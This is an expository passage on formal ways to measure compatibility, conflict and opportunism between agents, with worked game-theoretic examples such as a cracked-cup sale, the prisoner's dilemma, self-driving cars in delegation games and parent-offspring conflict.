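Luo and colleagues call an action that meets the conditions "likely", by which they mean only that it is among the rational alternatives. They attach no probability to it. A rational agent will take the action if it is the only such alternative, but if there are ten, the theorem cannot be used to predict which one the agent will pick. In Williamson's account, a supplier who faces an unprotected risk must charge more to break even than one with a safeguard, so buyers may be willing to provide the safeguard. But to decide whether a $5 inspection is worth paying for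 on a $30 cup, a marketplace needs to know roughly how often sellers cheat, and a warning that cheating is "likely" in this sense does not include that information.

The theorem's second condition follows from the first, because the actual state is in the actor's knowledge set and φ must therefore be true there. Listing it separately is still useful, since we can check it without knowing what anybody knows. The three conditions also omit a requirement in the definition of knowledge asymmetry, that the actor know the other agent is ignorant. If the drinker hasn't noticed the crack but the seller thinks they might have, all three conditions can hold without the sale being opportunistic by the definition. The conditions therefore produce some false positives, but they don't miss any opportunism that is among the actor's rational alternatives.

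### Three ways to rule it out

The full prediction requires a lot of information, but a marketplace often needs to know only where opportunism can't happen, so that it can leave those sales alone. Any one of three conditions is enough to rule out opportunism.

The first condition that rules out opportunism is equal knowledge. If an action is opportunistic, φ is true in every state in the actor's knowledge set and false in at least one state in the other agent's, so the two sets can't be the same. It is enough for the other agent to know at least as much as the actor, because their knowledge set then contains no state that the actor has ruled out. An actor can still do harm openly, as a mugger does, without being opportunistic.

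The second condition is that the agents have identical value systems. One action can't both promote and demote the same value, so the actor can't gain while the other agent loses.

The third is compatibility with respect to the transition, which means that φ is false. An action is opportunistic only if the actor knows φ, and nobody can know something false, so the action can't be opportunistic.

This last proof is short because opportunism, by definition, requires a condition that compatibility rules out. The result is still the most useful of the three. Luo and colleagues proved only the first two in their workshop paper, and those alone might suggest that agents with different values and unequal knowledge are always a danger to each other. Luo added the third in the thesis because the buyer who wants an ornament is a counterexample to that idea. The table below applies the results to variations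 on the sale.

| Sale | Is opportunism possible? |
|---|---|
| The seller shows the drinker the crack, then sells the cup | No: equal knowledge |
| The seller passes the cracked cup to a partner, and both care only that their shop has money | No: identical values |
| The seller says nothing and sells the cracked cup to the buyer who wants an ornament | No: compatible |
| The seller says nothing and sells the drinker a sound cup | No: compatible |
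| The seller says nothing and sells the drinker the cracked cup | Yes |

People who trade usually want different things and know different things about the goods, so the first two conditions rarely hold in a market. Compatibility can still hold, and we can check it without finding out what either side knows.

We have to know what the sale will do, which is a problem if the marketplace can't see inside the box. If it doesn't know whether the cup is cracked, it can't clear a sale to a buyer who wants to drink from it, but it can clear a sale to a buyer who wants an ornament, because that sale is compatible either way. In practice, the marketplace should skip an inspection only if the sale would be compatible in every state that the marketplace itself considers possible.

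### Checking a whole system

Luo also gives an algorithm that checks whether a system allows any opportunism, given a complete description of the system. For each transition, it finds the most important value that changes for the actor and for the other agent, then tests the theorem's conditions. It returns yes and stops as soon as a transition meets all of them.

The cup sale is a small example in which the seller is the actor and the drinker is the other agent. It has four states, because the cup is either cracked or sound and either unsold or sold. The seller can sell in the two unsold states and do nothing in any of the four, which makes six transitions.

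In the sale of the cracked cup, the seller's knowledge set contains one state, in which φ is true. The drinker's contains two, and φ is false in the one where the cup is sound, so their knowledge is unequal. The seller gains from the sale and the drinker loses. The seller's only other action is to do nothing, which doesn't dominate selling because it leaves the seller without the money. The algorithm therefore returns opportunism and stops.

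If we let the search continue to get a full list, it rules out the other five transitions, because selling the sound cup doesn't hurt the drinker and doing nothing doesn't benefit the seller. The whole search takes at most 18 checks of φ, three for each transition, and one comparison between two actions.

Luo proves that the running time is O(nmk²), so it grows no faster than a constant multiple of nmk². The number of transitions is n, the largest number of actions available in any state is m, and the size of the largest knowledge set is k. The algorithm checks each of the n transitions and may compare its action with up to m others. Each comparison may pair every possible result of one action with every possible result of the other, which takes up to k² steps. In the cup sale, n is 6, m is 2 and k is 2, so nmk² is 48.

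Because each agent can rank all states, we can speed up the comparisons by checking only whether the worst possible result of a′ is better than the best possible result of a. For knowledge sets of k states, finding those two results takes about 2k steps instead of k². With 1,000 states, that is about 2,000 steps instead of a million.

The larger difficulty is the number of states. A market described by 20 yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ states, or just over a million. With ten actions in each state, there are more than ten million transitions. An agent who doesn't know ten of the facts has knowledge sets of 1,024 states, and nmk² comes to about 110 trillion. Luo's bound also covers only one actor and one potential victim whose value systems we already know. A market of 1,000 traders has 999,000 ordered pairs, although many traders will be similar enough for one check to cover them all.

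### Revealing the defect

If opportunism requires unequal knowledge, a marketplace can prevent it by telling the buyer what the seller knows. Luo suggests sending the buyer a 3D scan of the cup. In the model, revealing a fact removes every state in which that fact is false from the buyer's knowledge set. The scan shows a crack, so the state in which the cup is sound is removed and the buyer knows as much as the seller.

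The scan gives the drinker the same knowledge as the seller, so the drinker can now refuse the cracked cup. The seller's rational alternatives stay the same and still include selling it. If the drinker buys it anyway because no other cup is available, Luo doesn't count the sale as opportunistic. But their values are as incompatible as before under the formula for compatibility, because the drinker still loses by ending up with a broken cup.

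Disclosure works only if the buyer understands what is disclosed. Luo's proof requires the buyer to know already that if the cup is cracked, the seller will gain from the sale and the buyer will lose. Most people can work this out from a picture of a crack, but they might not if the defect were a toxic glaze and the marketplace sent them the glaze's chemical formula.

Luo also proves that revealing something to one agent never gives a second agent new ways to be opportunistic towards the first. But this doesn't protect anyone else. After seeing the scan, the drinker could buy the cup cheaply and sell it to a third person who doesn't know about the crack.

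Some information should stay private. Luo's example is the price the seller originally paid for the cup. The scan doesn't reveal this price, so the marketplace can disclose the crack and still keep the price private. If the buyer could work out the original price from the crack, the marketplace would have to choose between protecting the seller's privacy and disclosing the crack.

Luo's alternative is a rule that penalizes the seller whenever the seller has the money and the buyer has a broken cup. Since the marketplace doesn't know the seller's values, it has to consider each possibility. A seller who cares more about reputation than money would keep the cracked cup even without the rule. A seller who puts money first will keep it only if avoiding the penalty matters more to them than the money. Because the model only ranks values, the size of a fine matters only through its place in the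 ranking. A real marketplace would presumably also want to know whether a specific fine, such as $50, is enough to deter the seller.

### What the prediction leaves out

The model covers a single decision, without reputation, contracts or warranties. A seller who hopes the drinker will come back next month has a reason to be honest, but the model leaves this out unless we add repeat business or reputation to the seller's values. A warranty would also change the prediction, since the seller might have to give a refund as soon as the drinker filled the cup.

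Luo also assumes that the agents all know one another's value systems. Without this assumption, a seller who knows about the crack might not know whether the customer wants to drink from the cup or put it on a shelf. The seller would then not know that the sale will hurt the customer, so the sale would not be opportunistic under the definition. Whoever runs a marketplace also does not know the participants' value systems, and Luo proposes preparing for every value system they might have.

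Knowledge in this model is also all or nothing. Suppose a dealer knows that 99 of the 100 cups in a crate are cracked, and sells one to the drinker without looking at it. The cup might be the sound one, so the dealer doesn't know that the drinker will lose, and the sale is not opportunistic. A marketplace that punished only opportunism in this sense would give dealers a good reason not to check which cups are cracked.

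## Compatibility as a degree of agreement over all outcomes

Luo's test gives a yes or no for one action at a time, but people often have to choose a partner before they know which actions will come up. Two friends thinking of sharing a house would make thousands of small decisions there, and they can't test each one in advance. They would rather know how often they are likely to disagree and how much it would matter. For this purpose, we can treat compatibility as a quantity that covers all outcomes.

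The difficulty is where to place mixed-motive games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, between the zero-sum and common-payoff extremes.

### Correlating the payoffs

The simplest method is to list all the outcomes and check whether those that are good for one player tend to be good for the other. The usual statistic for this is the Pearson correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (one player's payoff falls in proportion to the other's rise) to 1 (they rise and fall together).

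In the prisoner's dilemma, the four outcomes give the players 3 and 3, 0 and 5, 5 and 0, and 1 and 1. Each player's average is 2.25. The correlation is the covariance of the two lists of payoffs divided by the product of their standard deviations, which here equals the variance because both lists contain the same numbers:

covariance = (9 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 − 2.25² = −2.5625

variance = (9 + 0 + 25 + 1)/4 − 2.25² = 3.6875

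correlation = −2.5625/3.6875 ≈ −0.69

By this measure, the players are closer to being enemies than partners. They also disagree about which is better in five of the six possible pairs of outcomes. They agree only that joint cooperation is better than joint defection. For the film game, where the spouses mostly want to be together, the correlation is 0.64.

Zizzo (2004), in *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, calls this correlation "game harmony" and averages it over all pairs when there are more than two players. Rescaling one player's utilities leaves the correlation unchanged, so the players don't need a common scale. If a player's payoff never varies, as when Bob gets 7 whatever happens, its variance is zero and the correlation is undefined.

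Harmony also predicts behavior fairly well. In experiments by Zizzo and Tan, the correlation between a game's harmony and how often people cooperated in it was above 0.8 for a set of well-known games and above 0.55 for randomly generated ones. The second figure is probably the better guide, since the first comes from only a handful of games. Zizzo also reports that harmony explains about 80% of the variance in behavior in 1965 experiments on different versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The correlation between the players' payoffs is negative in every symmetric version, but its strength varies. With payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, it is −0.22, much closer to zero than with 5, 3, 1 and 0, because the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is only slightly larger than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

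Harmony rises if the players care about each other. Suppose each player adds two-thirds of the other's payoff to their own. Joint cooperation is now worth 3 + 2 = 5 to each, the same as defecting alone, so neither gains by defecting. The correlation between their payoffs rises from −0.69 to 0.64. Zizzo proves that in any two-player game, if both players give enough weight to each other's payoffs, the outcome with the highest total becomes a Nash equilibrium.

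*On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (2025) examines correlation between players' utilities in games with random payoffs and many players. As the number of players grows, the probability that the game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes approaches 1, provided the utilities are positively correlated by an amount that doesn't shrink towards zero. That equilibrium may still be a poor one, such as joint defection.

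### Outcomes nobody would choose

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma gets a third option, burning down the building, which leaves both players with −100. Neither would ever choose it, but the building burns in five of the nine possible outcomes, so the correlation between the players' payoffs rises from −0.69 to 0.999.

In one sense this is correct, since the players care far more about the fire than about anything else in the game, and they agree about it completely. But it doesn't help us predict whether they will cooperate, because their dilemma hasn't changed. Two countries with nuclear weapons might also have a correlation close to 1 and still quarrel about everything short of war.

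Adding equivalent strategies can also change the measure. If each player can defect in either a red hat or a blue one, the correlation goes from −0.69 to −0.62, because more of the outcomes in the table now involve defection. Zizzo acknowledges this problem and suggests merging equivalent strategies first, which fixes the hat example but not the fire example.

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) deals with irrelevant outcomes by removing dominated strategies before correlating the players' payoffs. It uses rank correlation, which compares only the order of the payoffs. In its model of two people debating, the correlation is positive wherever it is defined, so there is always some room for cooperation. The method would remove arson from the example above. But cooperation is also a dominated strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, and removing it leaves only joint defection. We can't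 correlate a single pair of payoffs, so the measure is undefined for the best-known mixed-motive game.

In an Alignment Forum discussion of how to measure alignment in two-by-two games, the commenter jonasmoss points out that an ordinary correlation treats every combination of strategies as equally likely, which is rarely justified. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) therefore includes each outcome's probability in the definition, so anyone who reports a correlation must also state the probabilities they assumed.

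The choice of probabilities can change the correlation greatly, even when the payoffs stay the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation is −0.51 if both players independently defect nine times out of ten, and −0.88 if they independently cooperate nine times out of ten. The more cooperative pair looks more opposed because, when joint cooperation is normal, most of the remaining variation comes from one player taking advantage of the other. If the players always make the same move, sometimes cooperating and sometimes defecting, the correlation is 1, because they get either 3 each or 1 each.

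This matters when people measure correlation from behavior. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) does this for groups of AI agents learning to cooperate. It takes the extra rewards a designer uses to guide the agents' learning, correlates them between each pair of agents over the steps of an episode, and averages the results. It treats a value near or below zero as a possible sign that cooperation is breaking down. Measuring from behavior avoids giving weight to outcomes that never happen, but the result depends on the agents' habits as well as their incentives.

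The same paper adds a second measure, payoff imbalance, which for two agents is essentially the difference between their total rewards divided by the sum of those rewards. It measures inequality that correlation can't detect. If two business partners split every profit 100 to 1, their rewards are perfectly correlated, so their incentives are aligned by the first measure. But the imbalance is 99/101, or about 0.98, and the partner with the smaller share might still object.

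### Rating what an agent does

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different kind of measure in 2021, in answer to the same Alignment Forum question. It rates how good B's choice is for A, on a scale from the worst that B could have done for A to the best. A's own strategy stays fixed throughout:

alignment of B with A = (A's expected payoff − the lowest B could give A) / (the highest B could give A − the lowest)

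In the prisoner's dilemma, if A cooperates, B can give A either 3 or 0. If both cooperate, the score is therefore (3 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1. If A defects, B can give A either 5 or 1, so if both defect, the score is (1 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0. If B cooperates with probability ½, the score is ½ whether A cooperates or defects.

Unlike correlation, Kosoy's measure can give different results in the two directions. When A cooperates and B defects, A's alignment with B is 1 and B's alignment with A is 0, which sensibly describes someone helping a person who is cheating them.

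Like Luo's test, the measure rates one agent's action, but Luo compares the action's result with the state before it, while Kosoy compares it with the results of the other actions the agent could have taken. Suppose the drinker values a sound cup at 10, no sale at 0 and a cracked cup at −5. The seller scores 1 for selling a sound cup, ⅓ for selling nothing and 0 for selling the cracked cup. Now suppose the seller could also rob the drinker, which the drinker values at −20. The score for selling the cracked cup rises to 15/30, or ½, only because the seller now has a worse option, even though the drinker is no better off than before.

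A more basic objection is that Kosoy's measure rates an act and does not measure the agents' interests. B's utility function doesn't appear in the formula. In matching pennies, a player who deliberately loses scores 1, although the players' interests are completely opposed. That score is a reasonable description of a generous player, but someone choosing a housemate wants to know what the housemate will do next month, and one generous act is weak evidence of that.

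We can bring in B's interests by assuming that B always chooses what is best for B. B then scores 1 in the driving game. In matching pennies, we have to let B choose after seeing A's coin. Otherwise, if A plays heads and tails at random, B's choice doesn't affect A's average payoff and the formula divides zero by zero. When B sees the coin, B always wins and scores 0. B also scores 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, since B always defects. This version therefore gives the prisoner's dilemma the same score as a zero-sum game, even though both players would gain by moving from joint defection to joint cooperation.

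jonasmoss suggests rating the total payoff instead. The score is 0 if the total is the lowest in the table, and 1 if it is as high as it would be if both players got their favorite outcomes at once. In the prisoner's dilemma the lowest total is 2 and the two favorites add up to 10. Joint cooperation therefore scores (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = ½, cooperating alone gives ⅜, and joint defection gives 0.

Adding payoffs brings back the problem of comparing different people's utilities. Every outcome of matching pennies scores 0, as it should. If we multiply the column player's utilities by ten, nobody's preferences change, but the score becomes 0.9 whenever the column player wins.

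### Separating preferences from competence

Two people can get a bad result because they want different things or because they are bad at working together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures these two causes separately. In a delegation game, each principal (normally a person) hands all decisions to one agent (normally a machine), and the agents then interact.

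In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for taking the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront road. If both cars take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront road.

| Two cars | Autobahn | Beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

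Four things can go wrong. A car may take the autobahn when its passenger would rather see the sea. It may aim for the right road but miscalculate. The two cars' aims may conflict, since they can't both have the autobahn to themselves. Or the cars may fail to reach an arrangement that would suit them both, such as taking turns.

To compare the preferences of a car and its passenger, Sourbut and colleagues first remove the arbitrary parts of each utility function. They subtract a constant c and divide by a length m, so that two utility functions end up identical exactly when they represent the same preferences. In their experiments, c is the average utility over all outcomes, and m is the square root of the sum of the squares of what remains. Individual alignment is then

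1 − ½ × (the distance between the two normalized utility functions)

It is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. With this choice of c and m, it is the correlation on a different scale, because the distance depends only on the correlation ρ:

individual alignment = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2)

The scale is not evenly spaced. Preferences with no correlation score 0.29, so a score of 0.5 already means a correlation of 0.5.

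Collective alignment applies the same idea to a group by measuring how far each agent's preferences are from those of an imaginary agent who wants only to maximize the group's welfare. Agents with a larger m get more weight. The table below applies this measure to five games, using the same c and m. The last two columns give the best average payoff available and the average payoff if each player got their own favorite outcome, even if those outcomes differ.

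| Game | Correlation | Collective alignment | Best average | Average of favorites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.69 | 0.08 | 3 | 5 |
| Two cars | 0.15 | 0.35 | 4 | 6 |
| Choosing a film | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Choosing a side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the two cars, the best average is 4, with one car on each road, while the ideal is 6, with each car alone on the autobahn. Skill can't close this gap, because the cars can't both be alone on the autobahn. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the gap is at most a constant times (1 − collective alignment), so it disappears when alignment is perfect. For the cars, this limit is 2.8 and the actual gap is 2.

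Low alignment doesn't imply a gap, however. Suppose a couple have the same favorite film and opposite opinions about every other film. Their alignment is low because the score covers all outcomes, including films they never have to watch. But there is no gap, because they can watch the favorite they share.

Sourbut and colleagues decide against counting only the outcomes that self-interested agents would reach in equilibrium. Which outcomes are equilibria depends on how competent the agents are, and they want to separate competence from agreement between preferences. They argue that how a game turns out doesn't change how far the players' preferences agree. This is a good answer if we want to describe the preferences themselves, but it is less helpful to the couple, who only want to know whether their evening will be pleasant.

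Competence is measured separately from compatibility. An agent's individual capability is how far it gets from the worst to the best payoff available to it, given what the others do. If the other car is on the beachfront, a car can get 6 on the autobahn or 0 on the beachfront, so one that tosses a coin gets 3 on average and has a capability of ½. Collective capability is how far the group gets from its worst equilibrium towards its best average payoff. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is a traffic jam, where the average payoff is 3 and the collective capability is 0. If one car takes the beachfront instead, the average rises to 4 and the collective capability to 1, although that car gets 2 instead of 3. If they take turns, each averages 4.

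As in the driving game, good preferences can't make up for poor coordination. Sourbut and colleagues construct a family of games in which every agent shares its principal's preferences and always makes its best choice. Collective alignment in these games comes as close to 1 as we like, yet the only equilibrium loses almost all the available welfare.

Agents that are aligned with their principals and good at cooperating will reach an outcome that leaves no Pareto improvement for the principals, but it may not have the highest total welfare. Suppose one passenger would miss a flight by taking the slow road and the other would only miss the start of a film. If the cars give both passengers' preferences equal weight, they might toss a coin for the autobahn.

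Sourbut and colleagues tested how much each factor matters by generating random delegation games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one of the four measures at a time, kept the other three at 0.9, and averaged the principals' welfare over 25 games at each step. Welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. The general pattern was the same in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though their theoretical limits on welfare loss were less precise there.

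They also tried to estimate the four measures from samples of outcomes and payoffs, and found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. If agents always play badly together, an observer may never see the outcomes they missed, and so can't tell how much better they could have done. But the samples included every agent's payoffs, which a real observer would usually have to guess.

Collective alignment depends on the scale of people's utilities, as jonasmoss's coefficient does. Multiplying one player's utilities in matching pennies by ten raises it from 0 to 0.67. Sourbut and colleagues use m to represent how strong an agent's preferences are, so they intend this increase if one player really does care ten times as much. Individual alignment doesn't depend on scale because it normalizes each utility function separately. We can use the same formula for any two agents, so it is safer when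 nobody knows how to compare the strength of their preferences.

### Agreeing about food and not about furniture

Two agents may agree about some subjects but not others, and a single score for the pair can hide this. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, therefore score a population separately for each "problem area", such as grocery shopping. In each area, an agent has at most one goal, and every pair of goals has a probability of being incompatible. Misalignment in that area is the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals.

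If all the goals exclude one another, misalignment depends only on how many agents hold each. Suppose 50 of 100 agents want a dam in a valley and 50 want no dam. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ways to pick a first agent and then a second, and the two disagree in 2 × 50 × 50 = 5,000 of them. Misalignment is therefore 5,000/9,900, or 0.505. It is slightly more than half because 50 of the 99 agents left after the first pick are on the other side. With a split of 90 to 10, misalignment falls to 0.18. With k equally popular goals in a large population, it approaches (k − 1)/k, which is about 0.67 for three goals and 0.75 for four.

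Agents also differ in how much they care about each area. Kierans and colleagues give each agent a weight from 0 to 1 for each area and multiply the probability of conflict between two agents by the geometric mean of their weights, √(w₁w₂). The product is zero if either agent doesn't care at all. This is reasonable for two people with opinions about a dam, but less so for a factory owner who doesn't care about the river and a swimmer who does, because people often harm others through indifference to their interests.

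The paper's main example has three agents: a customer, a shop and the shop's recommendation system. When the customer buys food, every pair of goals has a conflict of 0.1, because familiar groceries and quick checkout suit everyone. When the customer buys household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, the shop wants to clear its stock, and the recommendation system tries to maximize the value of the basket. The customer's conflict with the recommendation system is then 0.9.

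| Pair | Food: conflict × weight | Household goods: conflict × weight |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and shop | 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.32 |
| Customer and recommendation system | 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.70 |
| Shop and recommendation system | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.25 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.42** |

The customer's and the recommendation system's preferences mostly agree about dinner but conflict over discounted holiday decorations. The best argument for keeping the areas separate is that the same two agents can be compatible in one and not in the other. Keeping them separate also helps the customer decide what to buy through the app, such as groceries, and what to buy elsewhere, such as decorations.

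Averaging over areas loses this information. The overall score here is 0.26, which doesn't match either kind of shopping. If we added eight more areas in which all three agents agreed, the score would fall to 0.05, but the customer would regret the late-night purchases just as much.

A second example, with self-driving cars and pedestrians, has a similar problem. Both groups want to avoid each of eight kinds of traffic event, but they may disagree about how. Even if we assume complete conflict in every area, the formula gives an even mix of 1,000 cars and pedestrians a misalignment score of only about 0.11. Hitting pedestrians scores 0.35 by itself, but most of the eight areas, such as stop signs and blocked routes, have low weights and bring the average down. The average therefore obscures the conflict that probably matters most to pedestrians. Kierans and colleagues note that misalignment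 is low at almost all times and confirm that the weights are the reason.

The conflict numbers in the shopping example are also assumptions, so they illustrate the method but aren't evidence of how real shops behave. The model doesn't include power, so a customer and a recommendation system with incompatible goals get the same score whether the system can only suggest a purchase or can charge the customer's card by itself.

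### From overall agreement to a single action

The friends looking for a house may want to use an overall score to make predictions about particular decisions. They can do this if each judges a change by adding up its effects on the same features, with fixed weights. Suppose Ann cares only about size, and Ben cares equally about size and quiet. We can write their weights for size and quiet as arrows, (1, 0) for Ann and (1, 1) for Ben. The angle between the arrows is 45 degrees.

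A change in the house is also an arrow. One more unit of size and two fewer of quiet is the arrow (1, −2), which is worth 1 to Ann and 1 − 2 = −1 to Ben, so they disagree about it. Ann and Ben each like every change that points less than 90 degrees away from their own arrow and dislike every change that points more than 90 degrees away.

Now imagine that changes come in random directions. The line at right angles to Ann's arrow separates the changes she likes from those she dislikes, and Ben has a similar line. If the angle between their arrows is θ, the two lines also cross at θ. They divide the circle of possible directions into four wedges, and Ann and Ben disagree in two of these, each θ wide. Out of a full circle of 2π (measured in radians), they therefore disagree in

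2θ/2π = θ/π

of all directions. At 45 degrees this is one change in four. The result is the same with more than two features, because only the part of a change that lies in the plane of the two arrows makes any difference to the angle between them and the change's sign for each person.

Suppose instead that Ann chooses the direction of a change of fixed length, and picks the one that is best for her. Ben then gets cos θ times what he would get from the change of that length that is best for him.

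| Angle between the weights | Share of random changes they disagree about | Ben's gain from Ann's best change, compared with his own best |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | None | 100% |
| 45° | One in four | 71% |
| 60° | One in three | 50% |
| 90° | One in two | 0% |
| 135° | Three in four | −71% |
| 180° | All | −100% |

When the angle between Ann's and Ben's values is below 90 degrees, the action that is best for one always helps the other too. At 60 degrees they disagree on a third of random changes, but Ben still gets half of his maximum gain when Ann acts only on her own values. So two people with noticeably different values may both do well if one makes all the decisions, provided that person can do exactly what they want.

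An action fails Luo's test only if the actor gains and the other agent loses. At 45 degrees, the two agents disagree about one change in four. If Ann acts at random, she gains in half of these disagreements, so one action in eight fails. If she acts only when she gains, she leaves out half of all changes but none of those that fail, so the share of her actions that fail rises to one in four.

This measure has two problems in practice. First, the angle depends on the units. If we measure quiet in units half as large, Ben's weight for each unit is also halved, the angle falls to 27 degrees, and the share of disagreements falls from 25% to 15%, though neither person has changed their mind. Second, real choices don't come in random directions. If every larger house in town is on a noisier street, with two units of quiet lost for each unit of size gained, Ann and Ben will disagree about every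 possible move.

Parents and offspring are a well-known example in evolutionary biology of two parties whose interests agree about most changes and conflict within a definite range. "Interests" here means only what would help genes to spread, whatever the parent and child actually want. *Troubled sleep* (Haig, 2014) sets out Robert Trivers's theory of this conflict, in which some extra care, such as another feed, helps one child by an amount B and harms the parent's other children by an amount C.

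A gene in the parent has the same chance of being in each child, so the care helps it to spread if B is greater than C. A gene in the child is certainly in that child, but has only a probability r of being in a sibling. The care helps this gene if B is greater than rC. Parent and child therefore have opposed interests only when

r < B/C < 1

For full siblings, r is ½, so the conflict occurs only when the cost is between one and two times the benefit. Suppose the benefit is 10. If the cost is 8, the care is in both the parent's and the child's interest. If the cost is 15, it is in the child's interest but not the parent's, and if the cost is 25, it is in neither's interest.

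The parent's arrow gives the child and its sibling weights of (1, 1), and the child's arrow gives them (1, ½). The angle between the arrows is about 18 degrees, so the interests of parent and child conflict over roughly one random change in ten. With half-siblings, r is ¼, the conflict lasts until the cost is four times the benefit, and the share of random changes that cause conflict rises to about one in six.

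Two agents who disagree about only one in ten outcomes can still conflict. Haig argues that babies wake at night to suckle partly because this delays the mother's next pregnancy. The delay can matter a great deal to the baby. In rural Senegal, 16% of children died in their second year if a sibling was born that year, compared with 4% otherwise. But a mother could have more surviving children overall with shorter gaps between births, even though each child was less likely to survive.

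Some evidence for this comes from two genetic disorders. Babies with Prader-Willi syndrome lack a group of genes from their father, and they suck weakly and sleep a lot. Babies with Angelman syndrome lack the corresponding genes from their mother, and they wake often. This fits the theory, because a mother's later children may have a different father and so are less likely to carry the first father's genes. Still, both disorders have many other effects, and the pattern is only indirect evidence about why healthy babies wake.

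Whether a family falls inside the range of conflict depends on the actual costs and benefits. *Parent–offspring conflict and the genetic trade-offs shaping parental investment* estimates these for earwigs, whose mothers feed their hatched young and may then produce a second clutch. A second clutch was in neither the mother's interest nor her young's when judged by the weight the young gained, but the same families may have been in conflict when judged by how many of the young survived.

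## Conflict as a feature of the situation

Ann likes to play the drums at night, and Ben likes to go to bed early. They can both do as they please if a thick wall separates their bedrooms, but not if the wall is thin. Their values are the same in both cases, so comparing their values alone can't explain why they get along in one and quarrel in the other. On the third view of compatibility, the explanation lies in the situation, especially in how one agent's options interfere with another's.

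### Options that block each other

Bench-Capon and Dunne (2002), in *No Agent Is an Island*, give a simple model of this kind of interference. An option is anything that an agent can choose to do. An option framework is a pair

OF = ⟨OP, conflicts⟩

where OP is the set of all options and "conflicts" lists the pairs that can't both happen. If one option conflicts with another, the second also conflicts with the first. Every option belongs to one agent but has a utility for each agent, which can be negative. An agent's total is the sum of its utilities for all the options that go ahead, including other agents' options.

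Ann and Ben have three options between them:

| Option | Who can choose it | Utility for Ann | Utility for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the drums | Ann | 4 | 0 |
| Sleep | Ben | 0 | 5 |
| Bake bread | Ben | 1 | 2 |

With a thick wall, no options conflict, so all three go ahead, and Ann gets 5 and Ben gets 7. With a thin wall, only drums and sleep conflict. Ann's best outcome is now drums and bread, which gives her 5 and Ben 2. Ben's best outcome is sleep and bread, which gives him 7 and Ann 1. They now want different outcomes, although the numbers in the table haven't changed.

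Luo's test, which fails an action if the actor gains and the other agent loses, gives the same result. Suppose Ben has baked the bread and gone to sleep, and Ann starts drumming. She goes from 1 to 5 in either house. Ben stays at 7 behind the thick wall but drops to 2 behind the thin one, so her drumming is compatible only in the first house.

When two agents choose conflicting options, Bench-Capon and Dunne assume that one of them "controls" the conflict, meaning that this agent's option goes ahead and the other's doesn't. A rule of silence after ten o'clock would give control to Ben. Bench-Capon and Dunne also suggest giving control to the more powerful agent, or to the option with the greater overall utility. The last rule would favor sleep, worth 5 in total, over drums, worth 4, but it assumes that we can add Ann's utilities to Ben's. None of these rules lets both Ann and Ben have what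 they want, but a thicker wall would.

### Conflict without blocking

Agents can also harm each other when neither blocks the other's choice. In Bench-Capon and Dunne's main example, agent a chooses p, q or r, and agent b chooses s, t or u. Option s blocks q, and option r blocks t. The best joint choice is q and t, which gives each agent 4. But q is risky for a, who gets −2 if b chooses s, and t is equally risky for b. If both agents choose the option with the best worst case, they choose r and s and get 1 each.

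Bench-Capon and Dunne suggest that the agents could agree not to choose the harmful options, r and s, and would then be free to act in their better interests. The remaining outcomes look like this:

| | t | u |
|---|---|---|
| **q** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **p** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither agent can now block the other, but this is a prisoner's dilemma. Agent a does better with p whatever b does, and b does better with u whatever a does, so they get 2 each instead of 4. The agreement helps, since 2 is better than 1, but they still miss most of the possible gain. To find every conflict, we therefore need to know how each option affects the other agent as well as which pairs are blocking.

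To know whether two agents will conflict, we need to know their values as well as their situation. Bench-Capon and Dunne look at a prisoner's dilemma in which the players win loaves of bread: two each if both cooperate, one each if both defect, and three for a lone defector, whose partner gets none. A player who cares only about their own loaves faces the usual dilemma. A benevolent player, who counts everybody's loaves equally, always does better to cooperate, because each act of cooperation raises the total by one. A player who dislikes the other, and counts their own loaves minus the other's, always does better to defect. Two such players are in a zero-sum game, although the payoffs in loaves are the same.

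### Cooperation, compromise and conflict

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, who designed rules for negotiation between computer programs, classified encounters between agents with different goals. In their theory, a goal is a set of final states the agent would accept. Its worth, w, is the highest cost the agent would accept to achieve it. A joint plan gives each agent a role with a cost, c, and the agents can draw lots to assign the roles.

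In a cooperative encounter, both agents are better off than they would be alone, because they can achieve their goals with less effort together. In a compromise, each agent would be better off alone, but they can find a deal that is better for both than doing nothing. In a conflict, no plan that achieves both goals is acceptable to both agents. An encounter can also be cooperative for one agent and a compromise for the other.

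The test that sorts them has two steps:

1. Look for a joint plan that achieves both goals and meets two conditions: c₁ + c₂ ≤ w₁ + w₂, and the cheaper role costs no more than the smaller worth. If there is no such plan, the encounter is a conflict.
2. If there is one, take each agent in turn and lower its worth to what it would pay to achieve its goal alone (if that is less), leaving the other agent's worth as it was. If some plan still meets both conditions, the encounter is cooperative for that agent. Otherwise it is a compromise.

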